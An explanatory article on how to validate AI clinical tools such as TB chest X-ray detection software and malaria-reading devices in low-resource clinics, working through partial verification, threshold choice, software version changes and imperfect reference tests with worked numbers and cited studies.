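# Validating AI clinical tools in low-resource settings where ground truth is scarce

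## Why the right answer is often missing

Clinics with few specialists, few laboratory tests and little means of following up their patients are adopting artificial intelligence (AI) tools that read X-rays, sort patients by urgency or check clinicians' decisions. Validating such a tool means measuring how often it errs on the patients the clinic sees. An evaluator does this by comparing the tool's output with the right answer for each patient, but in these clinics nobody may know the right answer.

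Suppose a man with a three-week cough comes to a primary care clinic in Kenya. He sees a clinical officer, a non-physician clinician with a three-year diploma in clinical medicine. The clinic has a digital X-ray machine and software that scores each image from 0 to 100 for signs of tuberculosis (TB), a bacterial infection that mostly attacks the lungs. The man scores 38, below the clinic's threshold of 50, so the officer gives him antibiotics for an ordinary chest infection and sends him home. He never comes back. His cough may have cleared up, or he may have got worse and either started TB treatment at another clinic or died. After a year the clinic has several thousand scores on file but can't calculate the software's error rate, because it doesn't know how many patients like him had TB.

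The ground truth is whether the coughing man actually has TB. Evaluators rarely observe this directly, so they rely on a reference standard, which is the test, panel or period of follow-up that a study uses to stand in for ground truth. A published accuracy figure therefore measures agreement with a reference standard, and a poor standard makes the figure misleading. For this man, the standard could be a laboratory test, a specialist's reading of his X-ray, the later course of his illness, or the health service's register of TB cases.

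### Four sources, all scarce

For TB, the laboratory is usually the best source of the right answer. Rapid molecular tests, in use since 2011, detect the bacterium's genetic material in phlegm. But *Diagnostic testing* (2025), part of the World Health Organization's annual TB report, shows that only 54% of the 8.3 million people newly diagnosed with TB in 2024 had a rapid test first. In South-East Asia the share was 41%. Of the 30 countries that WHO lists as having a high TB burden, eight had rapid tests at more than half of their diagnostic sites. Laboratories confirmed 62% to 64% of lung TB diagnoses from 2022 to 2024, and clinicians made the rest on their own judgement. Where a country's confirmation rate falls to around 50% or lower, WHO advises reviewing those judgements, since clinicians may be treating people who do not have the disease.

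All of these percentages describe people who were eventually diagnosed with TB, which excludes the man in the example. A clinic short of tests has little reason to test a patient whom its software has just cleared.

A radiologist's reading could supply the right answer for an X-ray, but low-income countries have few radiologists. *Closing the Cancer Imaging Gap with Pragmatic Innovation* (2025) summarises a study in the journal *Radiology: Imaging Cancer* that counted one radiologist per million people in low-income countries and 93 per million in high-income countries. Ghana has about three per million, compared with 120 in the European Union, according to *Radiologist workforce challenges and the burden of image interpretation in Ghana* (Ofori-Manteaw, Ofori and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a national audit in which 53.8% of X-ray facilities had no radiologist on site and more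 than half left every radiograph unreported, though many took over 10,000 a year. One of the eight frontline doctors interviewed for the paper said that without help "you resort to guesswork".

That leaves the treating clinician's own diagnosis, which is always on file. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa, against 3.9 in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD, so the clinician is often a clinical officer with no senior colleague to ask. WHO's *Africa's health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify* (2026) estimates that health workers across the African region correctly diagnose only about 62% of cases. A tool graded by its agreement with these clinicians would score 100% if it copied their diagnoses, mistakes included,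 but only about 62% if it were always right.

Many cases that no test has settled become clear with time. A chest infection clears up, while untreated TB usually drags on or worsens, so an evaluator could find the man again in a few months. Data on a far graver condition give some idea of how often clinics manage this. *Neurosurgical management of paediatric central nervous system tumours* (2026), an international study of hospitals that treat children with brain tumours, found that the median share of children followed up a year after treatment was 100% in high-income countries, 90% in upper-middle-income countries and 67.5% in lower-middle-income ones. A man with a cough has much less reason to return than the family of such a child. The obstacle is largely money and staff. In the Kenyan clinics that Agweyu and colleagues studied, a research team lost track of only 90 of 9,702 patients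 over fourteen days, though that is often too short a time to show that a cough was TB.

Finally, the TB register is incomplete. An estimated 10.7 million people fell ill with TB in 2024, but health services notified only 8.3 million, according to WHO figures reported by allAfrica (2025). More than a fifth of people with TB are therefore in no register. It is also hard to match a clinic's patients to the names that are registered. *Deploying medical AI in low-resource settings* (Al-Ganad, Al-Shahdhi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 44 studies, describes records that are on paper, fragmented or incomplete. *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care* (Brey, Gitau and colleagues, 2026) points out that clinics lose track of patients who move, miss follow-up or use several clinics. If the man's name is missing from the TB register, he may be healthy, sick but undiagnosed,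 or listed under another spelling at a different clinic.

### Three families of tool

What counts as a right answer depends on what the tool does.

Software that reads medical images is the simplest case. The man whose X-ray was scored either has TB or does not, so the score can be checked against a fact, however difficult that fact may be to establish. This kind of software is called computer-aided detection (CAD), and programmes use it mainly to look for TB where no radiologist is available. *Artificial intelligence-assisted chest X-ray for tuberculosis case finding*, a 2026 review of experience in low- and middle-income countries, notes that two-thirds of the world's people lack access to medical imaging.

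A triage tool sorts patients by how urgently they need care, and the correct urgency is hard to look up. The global health organisation PATH describes an example in its *Global Learning Agenda on Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025). Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, compared an AI tool's recommendations in 1,469 outpatient visits with its clinicians' decisions and with national guidelines. Agreement was 89% in routine cases and 76% in complex ones. Most of the disagreements arose because staff had entered incomplete information. The comparison helps locate disagreements, but it doesn't establish which side was wrong, or whether both were.

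Clinical decision support tools advise a clinician during the visit, and the newer ones run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Penda's version reads what the clinical officer types into the electronic record and raises a red alert when it detects something incorrect or harmful, at a cost of about four US cents per patient. One patient may have several acceptable plans, so even a well-equipped evaluator needs somebody to judge the advice. A tool can also fail by misinterpreting the question. In India, clinicians had graded the English answers of a chatbot for community health workers and found them mostly accurate. PATH recounts that a Telugu-speaking health worker then asked it about vomiting in pregnancy, and it replied about vaginal discharge. Grading typed English answers could not have caught this error, because it arose when the speech software mistook *vanthulu*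 for *panthulu*.

### A thousand patients

The standard measures of accuracy are easiest to understand with counts of people. Suppose a clinic learns, as it rarely does, which of 1,000 coughing adults have TB, and 100 do. Its X-ray software flags 90 of those 100 and 180 of the 900 without TB.

Sensitivity is the share of sick people the tool flags, here 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy people it clears, here 720 of 900, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are sick, here 90 of 270, or one in three. The next example uses the same software, with the same sensitivity and specificity, at a village screening day where only 10 people in 1,000 have TB.

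| | Clinic: 100 in 1,000 have TB | Screening day: 10 in 1,000 have TB |
|---|---|---|
| Have TB, flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Have TB, cleared | 10 | 1 |
| No TB, flagged | 180 | 198 |
| No TB, cleared | 720 | 792 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 80% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 90 of 270 (33%) | 9 of 207 (4%) |

The software is the same, but a flag that meant a one-in-three chance of TB now means about one in 23, because false alarms come from healthy people and the village has more of them. Screening a whole population lowers the chance much further. *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule* (Shetty, 2026) reports 129 new TB cases per 100,000 people worldwide in 2025. That figure counts new cases over a year, not people sick on a given day, but it gives the scale. If 129 in 100,000 people were sick, the same software would flag about 20,000 people,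 of whom about 116 would have TB.

Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the tool classifies correctly, does not show this effect, because it is 81% at the clinic and 80% in the village. Software that cleared every patient without analyzing any images would score 90% at the clinic and 99% in the village.

The clinic can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the threshold, the score above which a patient is flagged. If a higher threshold cuts sensitivity to 70% and raises specificity to 95%, the software flags 115 people at the clinic, of whom 70 have TB, so positive predictive value rises to 61%. It also misses 30 people with TB instead of 10. Which threshold is better depends on how many confirmatory tests the clinic can afford and how dangerous a missed case is. But the clinic can't measure how each threshold changes the errors without local patients whose true condition it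 knows.

In the village, the one case the software missed is among the 793 people it cleared, so an evaluator has to test all of them to be sure of finding it. At 1% prevalence, estimating sensitivity from 100 sick people takes around 10,000 reference tests.

Sensitivity and specificity vary between settings, so figures measured elsewhere can't reliably be corrected for local prevalence alone, though that would be much cheaper than a local study. People who reach a big hospital tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to see on an X-ray, and in places where many people have had TB before, old lung scars can cause false alarms. Language models have a similar problem. PATH cites written tests on which GPT-4o, a model since superseded, scored 12 to 20 percentage points lower in African and South Asian languages than in English.

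A low-resource clinic also has few datasets to borrow from similar places. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* (2026) cites a review of more than 7,000 clinical AI studies in which the United States supplied 41% of the datasets, and another review of 110 collections of MRI scans, none of them from a low- or middle-income country. India has begun to build its own datasets through a programme called MIDAS (Medical Imaging Datasets for India), which grades each one on how well it represents patients, its documentation, its technical quality and its governance. The first to earn a gold grade, in October 2024, held 1,000 images of mouth lesions from six cancer centres. It is useful for testing a mouth-cancer reader in India but not for a TB clinic in Kenya, and somebody would have to repeat the work for each disease and kind of image, and probably for each region.

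### Proxy measures

A clinic without right answers can still count how often clinicians accept the software's advice, how complete their notes are, and how many days pass before a diagnosis. Each of these is a proxy measure, something easy to count that stands in for the outcome that matters. Proxies are appealing because the outcome itself can be so rare that measuring a difference takes many patients. Agweyu and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda to work with or without language-model support and analysed 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within fourteen days for 196 of them, about 2%. At that rate, a single clinic could need a long time to detect any difference.

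Notes, by contrast, exist for every patient. In the same trial, experts reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the notes clearly higher when officers had the AI. The odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 1.74 times those in the comparison group. Treatment failed for 2.2% of the patients whose officers had the AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the estimate favored the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Anyone who had looked only at the notes would have expected a much larger benefit. A modest benefit remains possible, and newer models might do better than the one Penda used in 2025.

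Evaluators should therefore ask whether any stand-in for the right answer could improve while patients do no better. Some measures clearly could. Developers often grade a language model by how many words its answer shares with a reference answer, yet every word of "do give ibuprofen to this child" also appears in "do not give ibuprofen to this child". Other measures are harder to judge. A tool that scores better on accuracy might also lengthen consultations or send more people on needless referrals, as Brey and colleagues warn, and patients could then end up worse off.

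Almost any measure of a clinical tool, including sensitivity, can improve without patients doing better. Software that finds more sick people helps them only if treatment follows, and WHO estimates that health workers in the African region give appropriate treatment in just 40% of the cases they diagnose correctly. Such measures can still be useful. Good notes, for example, may help the next clinician who sees the patient.

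## Accuracy studies that use a laboratory test

The usual laboratory reference standard for TB is Xpert, a rapid molecular test on sputum (phlegm), but it is too expensive to give to everyone. In *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*, Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025) put the cost in South African communities at about $17 a person, including labour and equipment, or $169,000 for 10,000 people.

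Programmes adopt CAD largely to avoid the cost of testing everyone's sputum. They X-ray everyone and test sputum only from people who score above the threshold. Measuring accuracy requires knowing the true condition of people on both sides of the threshold, but these programmes learn it for almost nobody below it.

### Testing every patient

In the cleanest design, the AI score does not affect who gets the sputum test. Muyoyeta, Maduskar and colleagues (2014) used this design in *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Using a Computer Aided Diagnosis Program*, at a primary care clinic on the edge of Lusaka, Zambia. The clinic X-rayed consecutive patients with a cough, and an early version of a Dutch program called CAD4TB scored each image from 0 to 100. Staff asked every patient for sputum. Of 350 adults with full data, 96 had TB on Xpert. All 96 scored above the study's threshold of 60, but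 195 of the 254 people without TB did too, giving a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 23%.

The 59 patients with low scores also had the Xpert test, so the 100% sensitivity is a real measurement. It is less impressive than it sounds, though, because software that flags 83% of patients will rarely miss a case. Using the software to decide who needed Xpert would have saved the clinic 59 of 350 tests.

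The team had chosen the threshold using 969 earlier X-rays from the same population, with a radiologist's reading as the standard. Against those readings, its sensitivity was 78% and its specificity was 77%. Radiologists read X-rays as abnormal for many conditions besides TB, so a threshold that separates normal from abnormal lungs may not separate TB from other causes of a cough.

A larger study in Pakistan, *Evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of Computer-Aided Detection of tuberculosis* (Zaidi, Habib and colleagues, 2018), shows the trade-offs at each threshold. It used data from two private centres in Karachi that offered everyone with TB symptoms a free Xpert test, again whatever their score. Of the 6,090 people with a valid result, 925 had TB.

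| CAD4TB threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | TB cases missed (of 925) | Xpert tests saved (of 6,090) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97.3% | 30.3% | 25 | 1,590 |
| 80 | 91.0% | 50.7% | 83 | 2,702 |
| 90 | 85.0% | 65.8% | 139 | 3,539 |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 80 saves another 1,112 tests but misses another 58 people with TB, or about 19 tests saved for each extra person missed. A programme manager can see this trade-off and decide whether to accept it. If the centres had tested only people who scored 50 or more, they would have found 900 cases and not known about the other 25.

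Even these studies could not determine whether every participant had TB. The Karachi centres had no valid Xpert result for 755 of the 6,845 people enrolled. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Computer-Aided Detection of Pulmonary Tuberculosis in Chest Radiographs*, Breuninger, van Ginneken and colleagues (2014) excluded a far larger share, although their methods were stricter. At a TB clinic in Bagamoyo, Tanzania, they cultured every patient's sputum (tried to grow the bacterium from it in the laboratory) and reviewed each case after five months. Their main result used only 427 of the 861 participants: 194 with a positive culture, and 233 with negative cultures who had recovered. They excluded 270 people who had dropped out or whose condition was still unclear, and 164 others, most of whom carried related bacteria that do not cause TB.

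The people who remained were probably easier to classify. The median CAD4TB score was 34 among those who had recovered and 57 among the unclear cases. The area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen person with TB scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, was 0.84. It fell to 0.81 when the researchers put back the patients with related bacteria or with TB outside the lungs, a difference that could be due to chance. They couldn't put back the 270, because nobody knew whether they had TB.

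### Testing only the people the software flagged

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have TB, using the software from the village screening day, which has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. The software flags 90 of the 100 people with TB and 1,980 of the other 9,900. The programme tests all 2,070 and finds 90 cases. The other ten people with TB are among the 7,930 who go home untested. The programme's records therefore contain only 90 people with TB, all of whom the software flagged, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%.

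If only the patients flagged by the software get the laboratory test, the software's sensitivity will appear to be 100% even if it misses most cases. For example, if it caught only 40 of 100 cases, the records would contain just those 40, all flagged.

This is partial verification, a design in which only some patients, usually the flagged ones, get the reference test. It distorts specificity in the opposite direction, making it appear to be zero, because every healthy person with a test result is a false positive. Positive predictive value is still correct, at 90 of 2,070 (4.3%), because it is calculated only from flagged people.

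Partial verification is harder to spot when it does not produce a suspicious sensitivity of exactly 100%. *Computer-aided diagnostic accuracy of pulmonary tuberculosis on chest radiography* (Abuzerr and Zinszer, 2023) reports a sensitivity of 80.2% and a specificity of 94.0% for CAD4TB among 1,237 hospital patients with chest symptoms in the Gaza Strip. But the researchers took sputum only from the 96 patients who scored above 40 and also had symptoms strongly suggestive of TB. Of these, 77 tested positive and 19 negative.

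The published sensitivity of 80.2% is 77 divided by 96. The 19 people counted as missed cases appear to be the 19 whose sputum was negative, which would make that figure the share of tested patients who had TB. Nobody with a score of 40 or below had a sputum test, so the number of cases the software missed is unknown. The specificity has the same weakness, because it counts 1,072 untested patients as correctly cleared.

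Programmes in Vietnam had the same gap. *Computer-Aided Detection for Chest Radiography to Improve the Quality of Tuberculosis Diagnosis* (Innes, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) describes district health facilities where a physician and a CAD product called qXR both read every X-ray, 24,945 in all. The physician decided who had an Xpert test and rarely ordered one when only the software had flagged the X-ray. In the last three months the facilities confirmed 199 cases, of which the software had flagged 196, or 98.5%. Innes and colleagues call this figure "pseudo-sensitivity" and say that the true sensitivity is probably lower.

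How much lower the sensitivity is depends on how many untested patients had TB. In those three months, the physician and the software cleared the same 7,635 X-rays. If one in 200 of those patients had TB, the software missed 38 more people and its sensitivity was about 83%. The facilities also left 830 flagged patients untested. Some of them probably had TB, and counting them would raise the estimate, but the data are not enough to determine by how much.

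A randomised trial of CAD in Malawi also took no sputum at the outset from people with low scores.

The same problem can arise when a panel of experts sets the reference standard. *Performance of Computer-Aided Detection Software in Tuberculosis Case Finding* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports 92% sensitivity for JF CXR-1, a Chinese product, in 13 township health centres in Henan province. The panel re-read an X-ray only when the software and the local radiologist disagreed, so the study counted anyone whose tuberculosis both had missed as healthy.

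### Testing a sample of the rest

A programme can correct for partial verification without testing everyone. It still tests everyone who was flagged, but also tests a random sample of the unflagged. Each person in the sample then also represents similar people who were not tested.

In the example, the programme picks a random tenth of the 7,930 unflagged people and tests those 793 as well. Ten unflagged people have TB, so on average the sample contains one of them. Because each sampled person had a one-in-ten chance of selection, the evaluator counts that case as ten. The estimated total is 90 plus 10, so the estimated sensitivity is 90 of 100, which is correct. The programme uses 2,863 tests instead of 10,000.

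That is the average result, but a programme draws only one sample. Each of the ten missed cases has a 90% chance of falling outside the sample, so the chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

| Missed cases in the sample | Chance | Estimated missed cases | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 39% | 10 | 90% |
| 2 | 19% | 20 | 82% |
| 3 or more | 7% | 30 or more | 75% or lower |

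More than a third of the time, then, an evaluator who has done everything right again gets a sensitivity of 100%. Reporting the margin of error keeps this result from misleading the reader. When none of *n* randomly chosen people tests positive, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in *n*. Here, 3 in 793 would mean about 30 missed cases among the 7,930, so an honest evaluator with this unlucky draw would report a sensitivity between 75% and 100%.

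A larger sample narrows that range. Testing 30% of unflagged people cuts the chance that the sample contains no missed cases to about 3%, but takes 2,379 extra tests. Testing more heavily just below the threshold, where missed cases tend to be, is often cheaper. In Karachi, 26% of people who scored above 80 had TB, against 5% of those between 61 and 80, 2% between 41 and 60, and about 1.4% of those at 40 or below.

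Suppose that eight of the ten missed cases are among the 1,000 people who scored just under the threshold. The programme tests all 1,000, plus a random tenth of the other 6,930, which comes to 1,693 extra tests. It will find all eight, and each counts once because everyone in that band was tested. The random sample will usually miss the other two cases, which makes the estimated sensitivity 90 of 98, or 92%, close to the true 90%.

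A Ugandan team used a version of this idea in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds for chest x-ray-based tuberculosis* (2025). The team screened people aged 15 and over, with or without symptoms, and asked for sputum from everyone who scored above 0.1 on qXR's scale of 0 to 1, whereas the Vietnamese facilities had used a cut-off of 0.6. The lower cut-off left a much smaller group untested, and the team calculated accuracy under different assumptions rather than reporting a single figure.

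The weighting is valid only if the patients who get the extra test are chosen at random. In Vietnam, physicians had ordered Xpert for 242 patients whom the software had cleared, and three had TB. An evaluator can't apply that rate to all the cleared patients, because the physicians chose those 242 because they suspected TB. Refusals cause a similar problem, and so does failure to produce sputum. A healthy-looking person with no cough may be unable to produce any, and if half the sample can't, the remaining half is no longer a random sample.

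Innes and colleagues report that one way of using CAD described by WHO is to have a person check all the abnormal images and perhaps 10% of the normal ones. This resembles the random tenth, but the person looks at the same X-ray the software read. They can catch a shadow the software missed, but not TB that isn't visible on the image.

### Borrowing diagnoses from a register

An evaluator with no budget for sputum tests can use results the health service already has. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis*, collected X-rays taken between 2022 and 2024 at 39 hospitals and township health centres in Yichang, a city in central China. They later ran the images through JF CXR-1, took the radiologists' conclusions from the original reports, and looked up each patient in the national TB register. The study covered 93,319 patients, far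 more than any of the studies above, and 273 of them had laboratory-confirmed TB.

| | Software | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 13,515 | 679 |
| Confirmed cases flagged (of 273) | 229 (83.9%) | 70 (25.6%) |
| Positive predictive value | 1.7% | 10.3% |

The software flagged all 70 of the cases that the radiologists had caught, and 159 more.

Jiang and colleagues call the 83.9% figure diagnostic yield among those diagnosed, rather than sensitivity, because its denominator includes only people whom the health service found to have TB. They count any patient with TB whom no doctor suspected of having it among the study's 93,046 people without TB.

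If there were 100 such patients and the software had flagged 50 of them, its true sensitivity would be 279 of 373, or 75%. If it had flagged all 100, its true sensitivity would be 329 of 373, or 88%. The yield could be too high or too low, but too high seems more likely because the cases doctors overlook tend to be subtle.

The researchers call the positive predictive value of 1.7% a lower bound because it is calculated as if all 13,286 flagged patients without a confirmed diagnosis were healthy, although the study gave none of them a new test. Each one who turned out to have TB would add to the numerator and leave the denominator of 13,515 unchanged. In the example with 50 undiscovered cases among the flagged patients, the value rises to 2.1%. The 1.7% is unlikely to be wildly wrong, however. To match the radiologists' 10.3%, about 1,160 more of the flagged patients would need to have TB,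 five times the number of confirmed cases that the software caught.

A patient confirmed in December may have been healthy when the X-ray was taken in January. The researchers therefore counted a case only if it was confirmed within six months of the X-ray, which excluded 369 of the 1,123 records that matched the register. They acknowledge that the excluded cases may have been early or subtle, in which case leaving them out overstates the performance of both the software and the radiologists. The software's yield was 86.6% with a three-month window and 81.8% with a nine-month window.

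The register probably favours cases that radiologists caught, because a radiologist who wrote "tuberculosis" made a sputum test more likely. The software ran later and did not affect who was tested, so the radiologists' 25.6% is, if anything, too high. But the software also flagged 20 times as many people, which by itself would lead it to catch more cases. Even counting only scores above 0.75, it flagged 4,618 patients, nearly seven times as many as the radiologists did, and caught 189 cases.

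Jiang and colleagues suggest that radiologists read only the flagged images, which would cut their reading by 85.5%. The radiologists would still find all 70 cases they had found before, but they would find the other 159 only if the flag changed their minds. In Henan, Cao and colleagues showed radiologists 226 images that the software had marked as active TB but the radiologists had not. The radiologists changed their diagnosis in 30.

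### Choosing a threshold

Each maker recommends a threshold for its product, but WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale*, part of its screening guideline, leaves the choice to the user. Scott and colleagues show that the recommended threshold can be a poor choice. They pooled five studies that had looked for TB in South African communities, and compared 501 people with TB confirmed by Xpert or culture with 938 people who had tested negative on both. At the maker's threshold of 50, version 7 of CAD4TB caught 62% of the cases. To catch 90%, they had to lower the threshold to 5, where specificity was 45%.

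One likely reason is that more than half of the South Africans with TB had no symptoms, and the software did worse on people without symptoms. A quarter of all the cases scored below about 26. At a threshold of 5, the Kenyan man who scored 38 would have had a sputum test.

Scott and colleagues then estimated what each choice would mean for 10,000 people, 100 of them with TB. Testing everyone with a single Xpert test would find only 65 of the 100, because Xpert misses some cases that culture detects.

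| Who gets an Xpert test | Tests used | Cases found (of 100) | Total cost | Cost per case found and treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 65 | $305,338 | $4,698 |
| Scores above 5 | 5,545 | 59 | $220,036 | $3,745 |
| Scores above 24 | 2,987 | 50 | $145,636 | $2,940 |
| Scores above 50 (maker's threshold) | 1,082 | 40 | $89,086 | $2,207 |

The maker's threshold has the lowest cost per case and finds the fewest cases. The cost of each additional case is more useful to a health ministry than the average. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 24 finds ten more people at about $5,700 each. Lowering it to 5 finds nine more at about $8,300 each, and dropping the software altogether finds the last six at about $14,200 each. These figures leave out the people whom untreated patients infect, so they understate the value of finding the extra cases.

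To set a local threshold, a team collects X-rays and sputum results from local people, calculates sensitivity and specificity at every possible score, and picks the score that gives the balance it wants. WHO and its partners published a guide to this in 2021, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*. Scott and colleagues used it to calculate that they needed at least 138 people with TB and 138 without to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points.

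Finding 138 people with TB is the hard part. A team would need to test about 500 people at a clinic like the one in Lusaka, where 27% of coughing patients had it, and about 13,800 in a community where 1% have it. A threshold calibrated at the clinic is likely to be too high for the community, because people at clinics tend to be sicker and score higher.

Test results from flagged people alone can partly guide the choice of threshold. Innes and colleagues looked for the threshold that brought the Vietnamese programme's positive predictive value closest to 20% while keeping pseudo-sensitivity above 95%, to leave a margin above the 90% true sensitivity they wanted. The best threshold was between about 0.62 and 0.68, slightly above the 0.60 in use. Such data can show what a programme would lose by raising its threshold, because it has tested people on both sides of the higher score, but give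 little information about what it would gain by lowering it.

The right threshold also differs between groups of patients in the same place. In South Africa the area under the curve was 0.85 for people without HIV and 0.76 for people with it. Among people without active TB in Henan, the software correctly cleared 95% of those who had never had the disease but only 16 of the 36 who had, probably because of old scars. The Ugandan team tested separate thresholds by age and sex. Innes and colleagues doubt that a busy district facility could manage a different threshold for each group. One threshold used correctly may serve patients better than several that staff mix up.

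WHO first recommended CAD in 2021, conditionally and only for people aged 15 and over, and WHO (2025) has kept that recommendation. In June 2025 it also approved six products, which the Foundation for Innovative New Diagnostics had assessed independently (EATG, *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB*, 2025). Anyone who screens positive should still have a confirmatory test before starting treatment. WHO (2025) has since issued new target profiles for all TB screening tests, including CAD. Approval means that a product performed well enough in an independent assessment, but buyers still have to find the threshold that suits the people they will screen.

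### When the software changes

Makers regularly release new versions of their software, and a score of 50 may not mean the same thing in one version as in the next. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* (2025) compared versions 6 and 7 of CAD4TB on adults in South Africa and Lesotho. Version 7 was clearly more accurate, but the two versions needed different thresholds, and results also varied with the X-ray equipment. The maker of JF CXR-1 recommended a threshold of 0.35 for the version used in Yichang and 0.5 for the later one used in Henan. The same version can also need different thresholds in different places. Cao and colleagues note that the version they had used at 0.5 needed a threshold of 0.83 in Ho Chi Minh City to reach a sensitivity of 95.5%, and its specificity there was only 41%.

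A clinic that tests only flagged patients could easily overlook such a shift. Suppose an update lowers everyone's score by ten points and the clinic leaves its threshold at 50. Patients who would have scored between 50 and 59 now go home without a sputum test. The clinic flags fewer people, and a larger share of them have TB, because the patients who dropped out were the least likely to have it. The clinic still records cases only among flagged patients, so apparent sensitivity stays at 100%. The update looks like an improvement, even though the clinic is missing more people with TB.

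Scott and colleagues advise programmes to re-evaluate their thresholds after each new release, but this need not mean another round of sputum tests. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compares successive versions of a South Korean product on a library of X-rays built from a community screening programme in Ho Chi Minh City. A programme that keeps its own calibration images with their sputum results can run each new version on them and choose the threshold that catches the same share of cases as the old threshold did.

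The library has to include people who scored low the first time and had a sputum test anyway. If it holds only patients whom the old version flagged, the old version's sensitivity on it is automatically 100%, and the new version can at best match that, even if it would catch cases the old one missed. The maker must also never have trained the software on those images, or the new version will do better on them than on new patients. A change of X-ray machine requires new images, because the stored ones come from the old machine.

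## When the reference test is itself wrong

The calculations so far have mostly treated the sputum test as correct, but sputum tests make mistakes. In the South African communities that Scott and colleagues studied, a single Xpert test would miss about a third of the people with TB, and culture misses some as well. Such tests are imperfect reference standards, and their mistakes affect the score of any tool graded against them.

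### A good tool with a misleading score

In a hypothetical evaluation of 1,000 people, 100 are sick, and the AI tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The evaluator doesn't know who is sick and relies on a reference test with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. That test is positive for 80 of the sick people and 18 of the healthy ones, 98 in all.

Suppose the tool and the reference make their mistakes independently, so the tool is equally likely to flag sick people the reference detects and sick people it misses. The tool flags 72 of the 80 sick people and about 2 of the 18 healthy ones. It therefore flags about 74 of the 98, and the evaluator reports a sensitivity of 75%.

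The whole drop in measured sensitivity comes from the 18 healthy people whom the reference called positive. The tool correctly clears 16 of them, and the evaluator counts each one as a missed case. The sick people whom the reference missed don't change measured sensitivity here, because the tool detects 72 of the 80 whom the reference caught, which is still 90%. The reference's false positives lower measured sensitivity more where disease is rarer. On the village screening day, with 10 sick people in 1,000, the reference would be positive for 8 sick people and about 20 healthy ones, and the same tool would look about 33% sensitive.

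Now suppose that the reference never raises a false alarm but misses 20 of the 100 sick people, including all 10 whom the tool misses. The tool flags all 80 people whom the reference confirms, so it looks 100% sensitive. The evaluator counts the 10 people missed by both as true negatives.

| Reference test | Tool's apparent sensitivity | Tool's apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 90 of 100 (90%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
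| 80% sensitive, 98% specific, independent mistakes | 74 of 98 (75%) | 796 of 902 (88%) |
| Misses 20 people, including all 10 the tool misses; no false alarms | 80 of 80 (100%) | 820 of 920 (89%) |

Mistakes shared by the AI tool and the reference test are probably common, because mild disease is hard for most tests to detect. They are easy to overlook, since an evaluator has less reason to investigate a good score than a bad one.

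### Malaria microscopes and molecular tests

Many clinics diagnose malaria by looking for parasites in a stained drop of blood under a microscope. PCR, a laboratory method that copies and detects the parasite's DNA, can find much smaller numbers of parasites but is too slow and expensive for most clinics. Several AI devices now look for the parasites in place of a microscopist, and researchers have tested them against both microscopy and PCR.

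*Diagnostic accuracy of an automated microscope solution (miLab™) in detecting malaria parasites* (Abdel Hamid, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of a Korean device on 190 patients at two rural health centres in Sudan. The device prepares, stains and photographs the blood sample, and its software picks out suspected parasites for an operator to check. Expert microscopists found malaria in 100 patients, and the device with its operator found it in 104. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.96. With those totals, kappa can be that high only if the 104 included all 100 patients the microscopists found, so the device's sensitivity against microscopy was 100%.

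PCR found 112 infections, including 12 that the microscopists had missed. The device caught only one of those 12, so its sensitivity against PCR was 101 of 112, or 90%. The device and the microscopists both look for visible parasites, so they tend to miss patients who have few of them.

Even a sensitivity of 90% is probably higher than the device would achieve in routine use, because the researchers deliberately enrolled 100 patients with positive microscopy and 90 with negative. PCR found infections in 13% of the negative group. At that rate, in a clinic where microscopy was positive for 200 of 1,000 feverish patients, it would miss about 107 infections among the other 800. Microscopy's sensitivity would be 65%, and the device's would be only slightly higher.

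The choice of standard matters as much for simple rapid tests. *Field and laboratory evaluation of Abbott-Bioline™ Malaria Ag Pf/Pv RDT performance* reports that Parascreen, a rapid malaria test, had a sensitivity of 100% against microscopy but 74.5% against PCR. It detected only 15% of the infections that microscopy missed.

A device can also be better than the microscopists who grade it. *Evaluating the diagnostic performance of miLab™ for detection of malaria parasites* (Addae, Awortwe-Quaicoe and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the same device on 300 feverish patients in Ghana, of whom PCR found 104 infected. The device detected 98 of these infections, while one routine microscopist detected 91 and another detected 62. The device also correctly gave a negative result for 194 of the 196 uninfected patients, a specificity of 99%. A clinic with only one microscopist may not know how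 accurate that person is. If the researchers had used the weaker microscopist as the reference, at least 36 infections that the device correctly found would have counted as false alarms, and its specificity could have been no higher than 84%.

Running PCR only on the samples where the device and the microscopist disagree would be cheaper than testing every sample, but it can only raise the device's score. As with the expert panel in Henan, nobody rechecks the cases that both missed.

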